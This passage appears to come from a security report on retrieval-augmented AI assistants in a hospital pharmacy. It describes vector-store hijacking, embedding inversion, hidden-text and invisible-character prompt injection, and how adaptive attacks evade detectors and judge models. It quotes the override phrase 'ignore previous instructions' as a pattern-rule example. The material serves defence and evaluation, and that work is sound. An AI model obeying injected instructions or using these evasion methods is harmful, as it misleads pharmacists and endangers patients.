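The researchers applied the law to SQuAD 2.0, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, using two embedding models, BGE-M3 and MiniLM. They also tested a weaker attacker who knew other questions about the target passage but not the user's exact wording. In each cell below, the first figure is for BGE-M3 and the second is for MiniLM.

| Threshold τ | Angle | Hijackable if the attacker knows the question | Hijackable if the attacker knows only related questions |
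|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% / 0.24% | 0.05% / 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% / 16.8% | 4.5% / 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% / 54.7% | 21.7% / 10.2% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% / 98.4% | 81.2% / 44.0% |

Even small tolerances are dangerous because half the margins were below 5.2 degrees for BGE-M3 and 7.4 degrees for MiniLM. The percentages leave out questions for which the search already ranked a wrong passage first. If all 4,690 answerable questions are counted, the 24.6% falls to about 19%. Each hijack was calculated separately with one altered vector, so the figures don't show that a single altered index could redirect all these questions at once.

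The 0.904 threshold comes from measurements of the 8-bit method on a Raspberry Pi and was set to accept 99.9% of honest MiniLM vectors. Few people would choose a threshold this loose, but an auditor who wants to avoid false alarms with that method would end up with a similar one. The 100% figure for BGE-M3 uses the same threshold, which nobody had calibrated for that model.

At the strictest threshold, many of the exposed questions in the other test collections involved exact duplicates, which can be swapped safely. In a pharmacy, however, near-duplicates include leaflets for different strengths of the same medicine, and confusing those could cause harm.

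Compressed stores are harder to audit this way because the auditor must also allow for compression error. The researchers set the tolerance at the largest error they saw in untampered data across five collections and both models.

| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions an attacker can hijack |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit scalar quantisation | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
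| 4-bit scalar quantisation | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Sign of each number only | 41–47° | 100% |

They then attacked a product-quantised FAISS index of 57,638 documents. For each of 60 randomly chosen questions, they picked a wrong document ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its codes to raise its score. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, and the chosen document came first for 25% of the questions. This is well below the 100% in the table, which is for an attacker who uses the closest wrong document and can choose any vector within the tolerance. Here the attacker started from a lower-ranked document and had to build its vector from codebook entries. A better search for codes might succeed more often.

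A separate test on a Raspberry Pi measured the effect on answers. The researchers added a note to the collection saying that the requested information was not available, and gave the note a vector that the audit would accept. They asked 100 questions, with three passages in each prompt.

| Condition | Note reached the prompt | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% | 12% |
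| Attack, τ = 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Attack, τ = 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% | 11% |

At the loose threshold, the attack reduced the number of correct answers without adding wrong ones, as expected from a note that says the information is missing. A note with a false dose might have done more harm, but a content reviewer would have more reason to stop it. The 0.999 threshold worked much better here than in the margin calculations because an off-topic note starts much further from the question than the closest competing passage.

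### Comparing codes instead of angles

If the hospital has the text, it can discard the publisher's vectors and compute its own, so the publisher's choice of vectors has no effect on searches. Computing vectors for 1,745 short passages with MiniLM took 72.9 seconds on the Raspberry Pi, and 57,638 documents took 277 seconds on a laptop processor. BGE-M3 is slower, at 966 seconds for 5,000 documents. A hospital server could easily recompute the vectors for a manufacturer's pack once a month.

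Recomputing vectors at ingestion doesn't reveal later changes to the store. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose an audit that recomputes the vector from the text, compresses it with the same codebook and compares the resulting codes with the stored ones. The audit doesn't need a large tolerance for compression error, because two computations from the same text almost always round to the same code. Exact comparison accepted more than 99.99% of untampered vectors with product quantisation and 91–99% with 8-bit scalar quantisation.

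The remaining mismatches occur where a number lies almost exactly on the boundary between two levels. If the boundary is at 0.25 and the auditor calculates 0.2500001, another processor might get 0.2499999 and store the level below. The auditor accepts either level in that case, but only the upper one if it calculates 0.251. It uses only its own calculation to decide which levels to accept, then replaces the stored codes with its own so that a dishonest publisher can't exploit the borderline cases. With suitable guard bands around the boundaries, this method accepted every honestly computed vector in the samples on three kinds of computer and detected all 60 altered vectors from the FAISS attack.

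An auditor who has recomputed the codes could replace the stored ones without comparing the two sets. That would repair the index but would not reveal that someone had tampered with it.

The guarantee depends on the auditor having an honest embedding model, the right settings and a codebook that doesn't come from the party under audit. Each code also has to belong to the right passage, and nobody may alter the store after the check, which is a reason to repeat the check on samples. The guard bands were measured for two models and have to be measured again after a change of model or hardware. The method doesn't cover the graph of links that many databases use to find nearby vectors quickly, so an attacker might still hide a passage by removing its links.

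Most of the audit's computation goes into recomputing the embeddings. On the Raspberry Pi, checking eight passages a second while the language model was answering slowed the model by 23–31%, so it makes sense to run the audit when nobody is asking questions.

### Signing each vector with its text

Recomputing the vector for every stored passage before every search takes too much computation. Checking a signature takes less, and Wanger proposes a scheme called VectorPin that signs each vector. He first tested whether ordinary anomaly detectors would be enough.

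Wanger's attacker is an employee who can add documents to the index and read its backups but can't take the original documents out of the building. The employee hides data by slightly altering the vectors and later recovers it from a backup. Wanger tried to detect this with an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine, two standard programs that learn what clean vectors look like and flag unusual ones. He scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

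| Change to the vectors | Average cosine similarity to the original | Isolation forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 0.964 | 0.638 | 0.796 |
| Stronger random noise | 0.874 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.501 |

This test used only 27 vectors for training and 41 for testing, but the detectors also scored 0.500 on the small rotation in a collection of 16,763 medical passages, because the vectors had hardly moved. Larger rotations that carried 256 bytes per vector were easier to detect, and the support vector machine scored 0.86–0.92 on them.

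The detectors failed completely against an adaptive attack. Wanger let the attacker see the support vector machine and adjust each vector to look normal to it. The detector's score fell to 0, meaning it rated the altered vectors as more normal than the clean ones, while it scored 1 against random noise with the same size limit. Wanger didn't test whether the adjusted vectors could still carry hidden data. An attacker who wants to misdirect searches can evade such detectors more simply by swapping the vectors of two passages. The collection still contains exactly the same vectors, so a program that looks only for unusual ones can't detect the swap.

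VectorPin doesn't depend on what normal vectors look like. Just after the model computes a vector, the embedding program creates a small record with these fields:

- a hash of the source text
- a hash of the vector's exact bytes
- the name of the embedding model
- the time and the identifier of the signing key

The program signs the record, and the store keeps it with the vector. A reader who has the public key checks the signature, hashes the stored vector and text, and compares them with the hashes in the record. Any later change to the vector produces a different hash. The check also shows whether the problem is a changed vector, a changed text, a different model or an unknown key, so an operator can tell possible tampering from a routine update that somebody forgot to sign.

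A dishonest signer can defeat the scheme. An insider who controls the embedding program can pair the dosing passage with the vector for storage temperature, hash both correctly and sign the record. Every check will pass, because the signature shows only that the signer paired the two, not that the vector represents the passage. Someone who steals the key can do the same. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied this kind of dishonest signer, who can be detected only by recomputing the vector from the passage. Wanger acknowledges the gap and notes that someone can copy a valid record to another collection unless the signed data include the collection and passage identifiers.

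Compressing vectors complicates the signature check. Wanger found that Qdrant searches 8-bit codes but returns the original vector when a program asks for it, so a valid signature on the returned vector doesn't cover the codes used in the search. With product quantisation in FAISS, the index can return only an approximation of the original vector, which wouldn't match the signed hash even if nobody had tampered with it. An operator would have to keep the original vectors as well, or sign the codes.

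### Proving that an outside company searched correctly

A company paid to run a hospital's index could save money by searching less of the collection, answer from last month's version or favour a sponsor's products, and the hospital would see only the final list of passages. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets the hospital demand a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure.

The company first publishes a commitment to each version of the index, consisting of a Merkle root for the stored entries and a hash of the codebooks. To search, it compares the question with the centres of groups of similar vectors, selects the few closest groups, uses the stored codes to score every entry in them, and returns the best matches. If the hospital challenges the result, the company produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the hospital check that the matches are exactly what the agreed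 search would return on the committed version without learning anything else about the collection.

Sorting is expensive to prove step by step. V3DB lets the company sort the scores outside the proof and then proves two simpler facts, that the sorted list contains the same entries as the original and that nothing further down beats the entries at the top. For the first, the proof compares two products at a random number r:

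(r − x₁)(r − x₂)…(r − xₙ) = (r − y₁)(r − y₂)…(r − yₙ)

If the lists x and y differ in anything but order, the products will almost certainly differ. With this and similar shortcuts, the largest proof in one comparison took 24 seconds instead of 527.

The researchers measured proving times on a server with 256 processor cores and a terabyte of memory, using two standard collections of a million vectors each.

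| Collection and setting | Time to create a proof | Searches that ranked the true nearest vector first |
|---|---|---|
| 128 numbers per vector, cheaper | 6.4 s | 44.7% |
| 128 numbers per vector, more accurate | 29.2 s | 50.4% |
| 960 numbers per vector, cheaper | 13.4 s | 15.4% |
| 960 numbers per vector, more accurate | 263.9 s | 18.8% |

The low accuracy comes from heavy compression rather than the proofs, since the same search without proofs was about as accurate. A valid proof can therefore accompany a search that missed the best passage. In the comparison of proof methods, the hospital's side could check a proof in about a hundredth of a second, and no V3DB proof exceeded about 250 kilobytes. Creating the largest one needed 447 gibibytes of memory, so a company would want to produce proofs only for disputed answers.

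V3DB doesn't prove that the committed vectors match their texts, or that the texts are true. It takes the question's vector as given, and the hospital has to find out elsewhere which commitment is current. The company can also refuse to produce a proof. A hospital that holds a copy of the index can repeat the search itself with much less computation, so the method is mainly useful when a supplier has to keep its collection secret.

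### Reconstructing text from vectors

An attack called vec2text can turn vectors back into text, so it is unsafe to delete sensitive documents and keep only their vectors, as some organisations do. One model generates a first guess at the text from the stolen vector. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model the victim used, and a second model revises the guess according to how the two vectors differ. The attacker repeats the embedding and revision until the vectors stop getting closer.

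Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the attack to two commercial embedding models and allowed up to five revisions. They tested it on 800 texts of 60–80 characters in each of five categories and counted exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
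| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The attack requires modest computing power. Training the two attack models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, and the trained models could then be used on any number of stolen vectors from that embedding model.

The health-related texts were short prompts rather than clinical notes, and many began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess. In every category of ordinary prose, the reconstructions averaged above 87 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, but those averages include the exact matches. A reconstruction could still score well with the wrong names or numbers, such as the wrong patient or dose. The results also come from a single training run per model.

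A leaflet passage of several paragraphs is much longer than these texts, so the percentages don't carry over to it. Elaasar and Lopes cite an earlier result in which vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts, but those are only a few lines long. The manufacturer's leaflets are also public. The vectors of pharmacists' questions are more sensitive, because a question is about the right length for this attack and may mention a patient. A system that caches those vectors to speed up repeated searches should protect them as carefully as the questions themselves.

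Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn how to convert the victim's vectors into those of the attacker's own model. Zero2Text needs no training for the particular victim. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model to find the ones that fit best. All the reconstruction attacks in that paper's comparison need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors, so keeping the model private makes the attack harder. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that combining several related vectors makes the reconstructed text more coherent, so splitting a document into passages may help less than it seems to.

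Adding random noise to the vectors can disrupt reconstruction, but it also affects searches. In Wanger's tests, noise that lowered the average cosine similarity to 0.874 reduced the share of searches that ranked the right passage first from 82.8% to 80.4%. He didn't test whether this much noise prevents reconstruction. Another proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number s. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector back to length 1:

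s·v / |s·v| = v / |v|

Since cosine similarity depends only on direction, the attacker gets back everything the search uses without learning s.

### Encrypting the store and the search

With encryption at rest, the database encrypts data when writing it to disk and decrypts it when reading it back. This protects the data on a stolen disk or backup if the key is kept somewhere else. The slowdown is generally small because modern processors have built-in instructions for AES, the usual cipher. Encryption at rest doesn't protect against someone who steals the database password, because the database decrypts the data for anyone who logs in. The hospital could encrypt the text of the passages separately with a key that the database never has, but the vectors would have to stay readable for the search, and an attacker could try to reconstruct the text from them.

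Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. To search for the dosing passage, the hospital would send 0.8 and 0.6 in encrypted form. The server would multiply them by the passage's numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, add the results and return an encrypted 0.96, which only the hospital could decrypt. This hides the question, but the server can still read the collection. Encrypting the collection as well requires multiplying two encrypted numbers, which is slower.

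The server has to do this work for every passage, since skipping some would reveal what the question was about. Tiptoe, a search engine that researchers at MIT and Berkeley published in 2023, hides the question in this way while searching 360 million web pages. Each search took 2.7 seconds, 145 core-seconds of server time and about 57 mebibytes of data transfer. A pharmacy's collection is far smaller, so its searches would need much less computation and data transfer. But running an ordinary search on the hospital's own server is simpler and keeps the question just as private from outside companies.

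Trusted hardware is a compromise between the two. The processor keeps the search program and its data in encrypted memory that the server's operator can't normally read, and signs a statement of which program is running. The search runs on ordinary numbers, so it avoids most of the extra computation that homomorphic encryption requires. Qiu and colleagues object that the hospital has to trust the chip maker and assume that the chip doesn't leak data through timing or other side effects. The protected program also has to run for every search, even if no one asks for an audit.

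Physical access to the server weakens the protection further. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory. This attack is open to an employee in the hosting company's data centre but not to a remote hacker.

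## Screening content for hidden text and injected instructions

Screening software examines the text itself, whereas the protections described so far work regardless of what the text means. It usually does this in stages, each requiring more computation than the last. It cleans the text, searches it for known phrases, scores it with a small trained classifier and, in some systems, evaluates it with a second language model.

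### What a person sees and what the parser extracts

Cleaning, or normalisation, has to make the text that software extracts from a document match what a person sees. In an example from AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, an attacker hides a white-on-white link in a file that explains where to download a company's software. The employee who approves the file can't see the link, but a chatbot may later give it to a customer.

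Text can be hidden in more places on a web page. Of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 1,996 were in the structured data that sites provide for search engines, 675 in code comments and 221 in metadata. To find text hidden in the page itself, the researchers loaded each page in a browser and measured its elements. The most common hiding methods were a text colour too close to the background (2,397 cases), another element covering the text (1,860) and a position outside the visible window (1,802).

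| Hiding place | How software can find the text | What removal can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, metadata and structured data | Discard everything the browser doesn't display | Publication dates and product details |
| Pale, tiny or covered text | Measure colour, size and position in a browser | Footnotes in pale grey |
| Page elements switched off until a click | Read the page's display settings | Warnings in an expandable panel |
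| Text layer behind a scanned page | Compare the layer with the image | The only searchable copy of the text |
| Invisible characters | Check each character's code | Correct spelling in some languages |

Hidden text is hard to judge because legitimate sites use it too. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio with the background was below 4.5. Web accessibility guidelines set the same minimum, and many legitimate sites fall short of it. A drug-information site may also keep its contraindications in a panel that opens on a click, and a filter that deletes all initially invisible text would remove them.

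Scanned PDFs have a similar problem. They often contain an invisible layer of text behind each page image so that people can search the document. A parser reads this text while people read the image, and the two can differ.

AWS recommends a "format break", which converts each document to PDF, turns the pages into images and reads them with optical character recognition (OCR). This removes white-on-white text, scripts and embedded files. But OCR makes mistakes, and one missed decimal point turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg. AWS also says its OCR service detects the English alphabet and ASCII symbols, which don't include the µ in µg.

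For dose tables, a hospital could use OCR only as a comparison. It would keep the parser's text and have a pharmacist check any words that OCR did not find in the image. An OCR mistake would then take a few minutes of the pharmacist's time instead of changing a dose.

### Invisible characters and excessive cleaning

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some invisible characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes two ways to hide a sentence in them. One uses two zero-width characters as binary digits, and the other uses "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters. A person sees a normal question, but a language model also receives the tag characters because its tokenizer keeps them.

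Filters usually work from lists of character codes, because a character that is invisible in one program may be visible in another. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and format characters had no visible effect when tested in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, but that some of these may show up in other programs or languages.

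Deleting every character on the list damages legitimate text. Persian spelling, for example, uses one of the zero-width characters. NFKC, a common cleaning step that replaces special forms of a character with the plain one, does worse harm in medical text. It changes "1½ tablets" to "11⁄2 tablets", and a platelet count of 50 × 10⁹ per litre to 50 × 109. NFC, a milder form of normalization, leaves fractions and superscripts unchanged.

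*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned text, recording every character removed or changed, and raising an alert if the raw text contained control characters. It also recommends that the filter and the model handle Unicode in the same way. Otherwise, the filter might approve a harmless question while the model reads that question with a hidden sentence inside it. The simplest way to avoid this is to give the model exactly the text that the filter approved.

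Cleaning doesn't remove visible instructions, and it may not remove instructions that an attacker has encoded as apparently random letters. AWS suggests detecting encoded text with a language detector, which gives ordinary English a high confidence score and encoded text a low one. The detector would probably also give a low score to harmless data such as a table of batch numbers.

### Pattern rules

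A pattern rule checks whether a text contains a listed phrase, such as "ignore previous instructions". This takes very little computation because a standard algorithm can look for thousands of phrases in a single pass, which made it practical for Khodayari and colleagues to search more than a billion pages.

In one study, rules for detecting injected instructions matched 20,350 pages in the Common Crawl archive, and review confirmed fewer than half of them (9,676). The other 10,674 amount to only about 9 false alarms per million pages searched. The number of instructions the rules missed is unknown, because the researchers used the same rules to find their cases.

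The benchmark *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) included a small set of keyword rules as a baseline for trained detectors. In the main test, the rules caught 3.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. On 1,472 harmless texts about security and related subjects, they raised 337 false alarms (23%). A longer list of keywords would catch more attacks, but an attacker can usually find a wording that isn't on it.

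### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to detect attacks from labelled examples instead of using a list. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore distinguishes between how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text and whether it could be deployed without causing too many interruptions.

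Most of these classifiers are small enough to run on every passage, but many read only 512 tokens at a time. Software has to split longer documents into pieces and usually keeps the highest score, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the document's length. If each piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a document of 20 pieces has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20).

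Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the data that agents receive from their tools. Two of the three test sets came from simulations: AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and chat, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model to produce outputs known to be clean. Liu then planted published attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every output that had changed as injected. The third set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks.

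The first two columns below show false alarms at each detector's default threshold. For the last three, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of the clean texts in that set caused an alarm.

| Detector | Clean outputs flagged, AgentDojo / τ-bench | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
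| Prompt Guard 2, from Meta (larger version) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which does badly on the agents' data. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message containing only "Password updated." A task usually involves several outputs, and one false alarm can stop it, so flagging 29.5% of outputs would interrupt 59.8% of tasks.

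Liu traced PIGuard's BIPIA score to its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. For that score, Liu used only attacks absent from those examples, but the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. Training on an attack's wording alone was not enough for reliable detection. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 texts and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine.

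Horizon-Labs had trained its detector on instructions planted in documents and tool replies, and Liu found none of the test attacks in the parts of its data that contained such examples. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. Only these two detectors have enough published data to check, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The pharmacy would therefore need to test a detector on the hospital's own leaflets and API replies before relying on it.

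The figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because Liu chose each threshold on the same clean texts used for the test. The AgentDojo detection test had 585 clean texts, so a 1% false alarm rate means about six false alarms. Low BIPIA scores, however, may understate the detectors' performance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that many BIPIA attacks are harmless requests, such as recommending a book, and that a detector is arguably right to let those through.

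Long documents gave very different results. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on academic papers, job applications and emails, using one kind of attack. Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack on papers and job applications, but it also flagged 75% of the clean papers, 41% of the clean applications and 95% of the clean emails. Splitting the documents would not by itself explain such high rates, because with a false alarm rate of 0.6% per piece, a clean paper split into 25 pieces would be flagged only 14% of the time. The older Prompt Guard flagged at most 4% of the clean documents but missed 62% of the attacks on papers and 42% of those on applications. Another detector, PIShield, flagged no clean papers or applications but missed 34% of the attacks on papers and 45% of those on applications.

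Some published scores don't measure how well a detector finds injections. In an early version of the test in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the attacks were single sentences of about 20 words and the harmless texts were documents of about 120 words, so a classifier could score nearly perfectly by measuring length alone. The researchers corrected this by inserting the attacks into the middle of documents. *Confidently Wrong* describes a home-made detector that flagged almost every harmless document on an unfamiliar subject, because it had learned to recognise the subject instead of the attack.

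### A second model as judge

A general-purpose language model can judge a text without special training, and the software can give it the user's request as context. Suppose a page includes an instruction to email the manufacturer about side effects. This is ordinary advice to a patient, but it would be suspicious if addressed to an assistant whose user had asked about storage temperature.

Liu tested two such judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Liu gave each model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability that the model's first token would be "Yes" rather than "No". With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the judges caught 55–57% of the AgentDojo injections and 54–78% of those in τ-bench. Horizon-Labs' classifier did better on both sets with less than a twentieth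 of the parameters.

The question put to the judge affects which attacks it detects. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 61–69% of the attacks hidden in code but only 1% of those that try to change how the model answers the user's own question. Liu asked the judge only about unwanted actions and did not try other wordings. An instruction to leave out a warning about kidney disease would change an answer without causing any other action, so the pharmacy would also have to ask the judge about altered answers, which would probably cause more false alarms.

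A judge also has to read the attacker's text, which could contain instructions aimed at the judge. AWS notes that general-purpose models give attackers more opportunities because they haven't been tuned to detect these attacks. In Liu's test, giving the user's request to a small classifier instead didn't help. One classifier, Sheltron, can accept the request as an extra input, though its makers don't document this use. Adding the request raised its false alarm rate on clean τ-bench outputs from 4.4% to 69.7%.

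### Why most alarms on the open web are false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let b be the share of texts that contain an injected instruction, r the detector's recall (the share of these that it catches) and f its false-positive rate. Then:

share of alarms that are genuine = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions at a rate of about 8 per million web pages. Given a million pages at that rate, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch all 8 and raise about 10,000 false alarms on the others, so only about one alarm in 1,250 would be genuine.

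The table shows how much it would matter if that count missed most of the injected pages. It also includes a hypothetical mailbox in which one message in a hundred contains an injected instruction. Every row uses the same detector.

| Feed | Injected texts per million | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web, as counted | 8 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Open web, if the count missed nine in ten | 80 | 79 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
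| Targeted mailbox | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

For even half of the alarms on the open web to be genuine, the false-positive rate could be no higher than about 8 per million. No test described here is large enough to show that a classifier achieves a rate that low. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,533 clean τ-bench outputs, but a detector with a true rate of about 2,000 per million could produce the same result.

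If the pharmacy's assistant read 2,000 web pages a day, this detector would raise about 20 false alarms a day and catch an injected page about once every two months. A pharmacist who had to review the alarms would soon stop reading them carefully. Software could instead drop the flagged pages, about 1% of the total, with little loss, because a search normally returns others on the same subject. But blocking 1% of replies from the regulator's API would sometimes leave a pharmacist with no answer.

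Requiring both a classifier and a judge to flag a page could reduce false alarms. If each had a 1% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, both would flag 100 of every million clean pages. But both probably misclassify some of the same unusual pages, so the real number would be higher.

The manufacturer's pack is much easier to handle, even though injected instructions should be even rarer there. If the pack has 6,000 passages, a 1% false alarm rate produces 60 false alarms in the first month. After that, the hospital can use its stored hashes to skip passages it has already screened. If 5% of the passages change, screening those 300 produces about three false alarms, few enough for a pharmacist to read properly.

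An average for the whole web is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. The confirmed Common Crawl pages were on only 285 of 24.8 million sites, so most searches will never return one. But an attacker who wants to influence advice about a particular drug will choose pages that assistants are likely to retrieve. The pharmacy's risk then depends on whether the detector catches the attacker's text.

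### Why articles about prompt injection trigger detectors

If a medicines regulator warns hospitals about injected instructions in online leaflets and quotes one as an example, a hospital pharmacy's filter may well block the warning. A rule that searches for the instruction's wording can't distinguish quoting the instruction from giving it, and trained classifiers often confuse the two as well.

Shire and Kim tested this with harmless texts about security, instructions, prompts and model behaviour. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote another 600 themselves. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 out of 1 on ordinary test data (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine). It flagged 1.2% of the ordinary harmless texts, but 31% of those from the public collections and 48% of those the researchers wrote.

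Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, the detector was confidently wrong about roughly a third of the harmless texts, giving them scores of 0.9 or higher. The researchers tried every threshold on all three of their detectors. None reached an F1 score of 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the public texts, and the lowest average flagging rate was about 23%.

Retraining the detectors on more harmless examples that look like attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on the researchers' own texts, but the false alarm rate on the public texts stayed well above 10%. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the style of those examples. Shire and Kim didn't test whether retraining on examples from the public collections would work better.

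Existing products also flagged harmless security texts. At its default setting, a widely used detector from ProtectAI caught 86% of the attacks in the main test and flagged 22% of the harmless security texts. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% of the harmless texts but caught only 37% of the attacks. All of these texts were prompts that somebody might type rather than documents that software had fetched, and the researchers chose them to be difficult, so the percentages don't predict the rate of false alarms in a pharmacy.

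One of the researchers' detectors flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts, and another flagged about 0.2% of them on average. Both flagged about 25% of the texts from human-rights judgments. If the same pattern holds for the hospital's feeds, most of its leaflets will pass, but regulators' legal notices may be flagged.

### Attackers who know the defence

All the detection rates so far come from fixed collections of attacks. A real attacker can reword an attack until it gets through, and can test versions on a private copy of any detector that is free to download.

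Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which they designed for each defence and improved through repeated attempts (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

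Four of the defences were detectors. The attack success rate was above 90% against ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags text readily, as its false alarms in Liu's test suggest.

Other kinds of defence did no better. Spotlighting, which marks which parts of a prompt to trust, held the success rate of fixed attacks to as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the rate from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model itself to ignore injected instructions. In a public competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated every defence they attacked.

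Conditions in these tests favoured the attackers. The researchers' automated attack on the detectors used the detector's score after each attempt, and the researchers put no tight limit on computing power. Someone planting a comment on a web page would not see the scores from the hospital's filter. The researchers also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Even so, a low success rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

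### Developers' figures and the case for layers

Model developers generally accept that screening won't stop every attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, though the company had just updated its browser agent with a newly trained model and stronger surrounding safeguards. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic's browser extension had an attack success rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker, which was still a meaningful risk. Microsoft and other companies likewise combine prevention, detection and measures to limit the damage. The argument for layers is that each one makes an attack harder, even if a determined attacker can get past any of them.

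Newer models resist injected instructions much better on their own. The security company Gray Swan tests how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published in July, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
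|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. With a sample that small, a true success rate of 2% would still be quite possible.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, which reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI uses the same family of automated attackers, GPT-Red, to train and test its models, and a new kind of attacker might succeed more often. The figure is also an average per attempt, so it isn't comparable with Gray Swan's results for 15 attempts. OpenAI has dropped two older tests because recent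 models score close to the maximum on them.

An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure of 63% suggests that some tasks are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt. The pharmacy would need to know which kind its own tasks are, which it can't learn from an average success rate.

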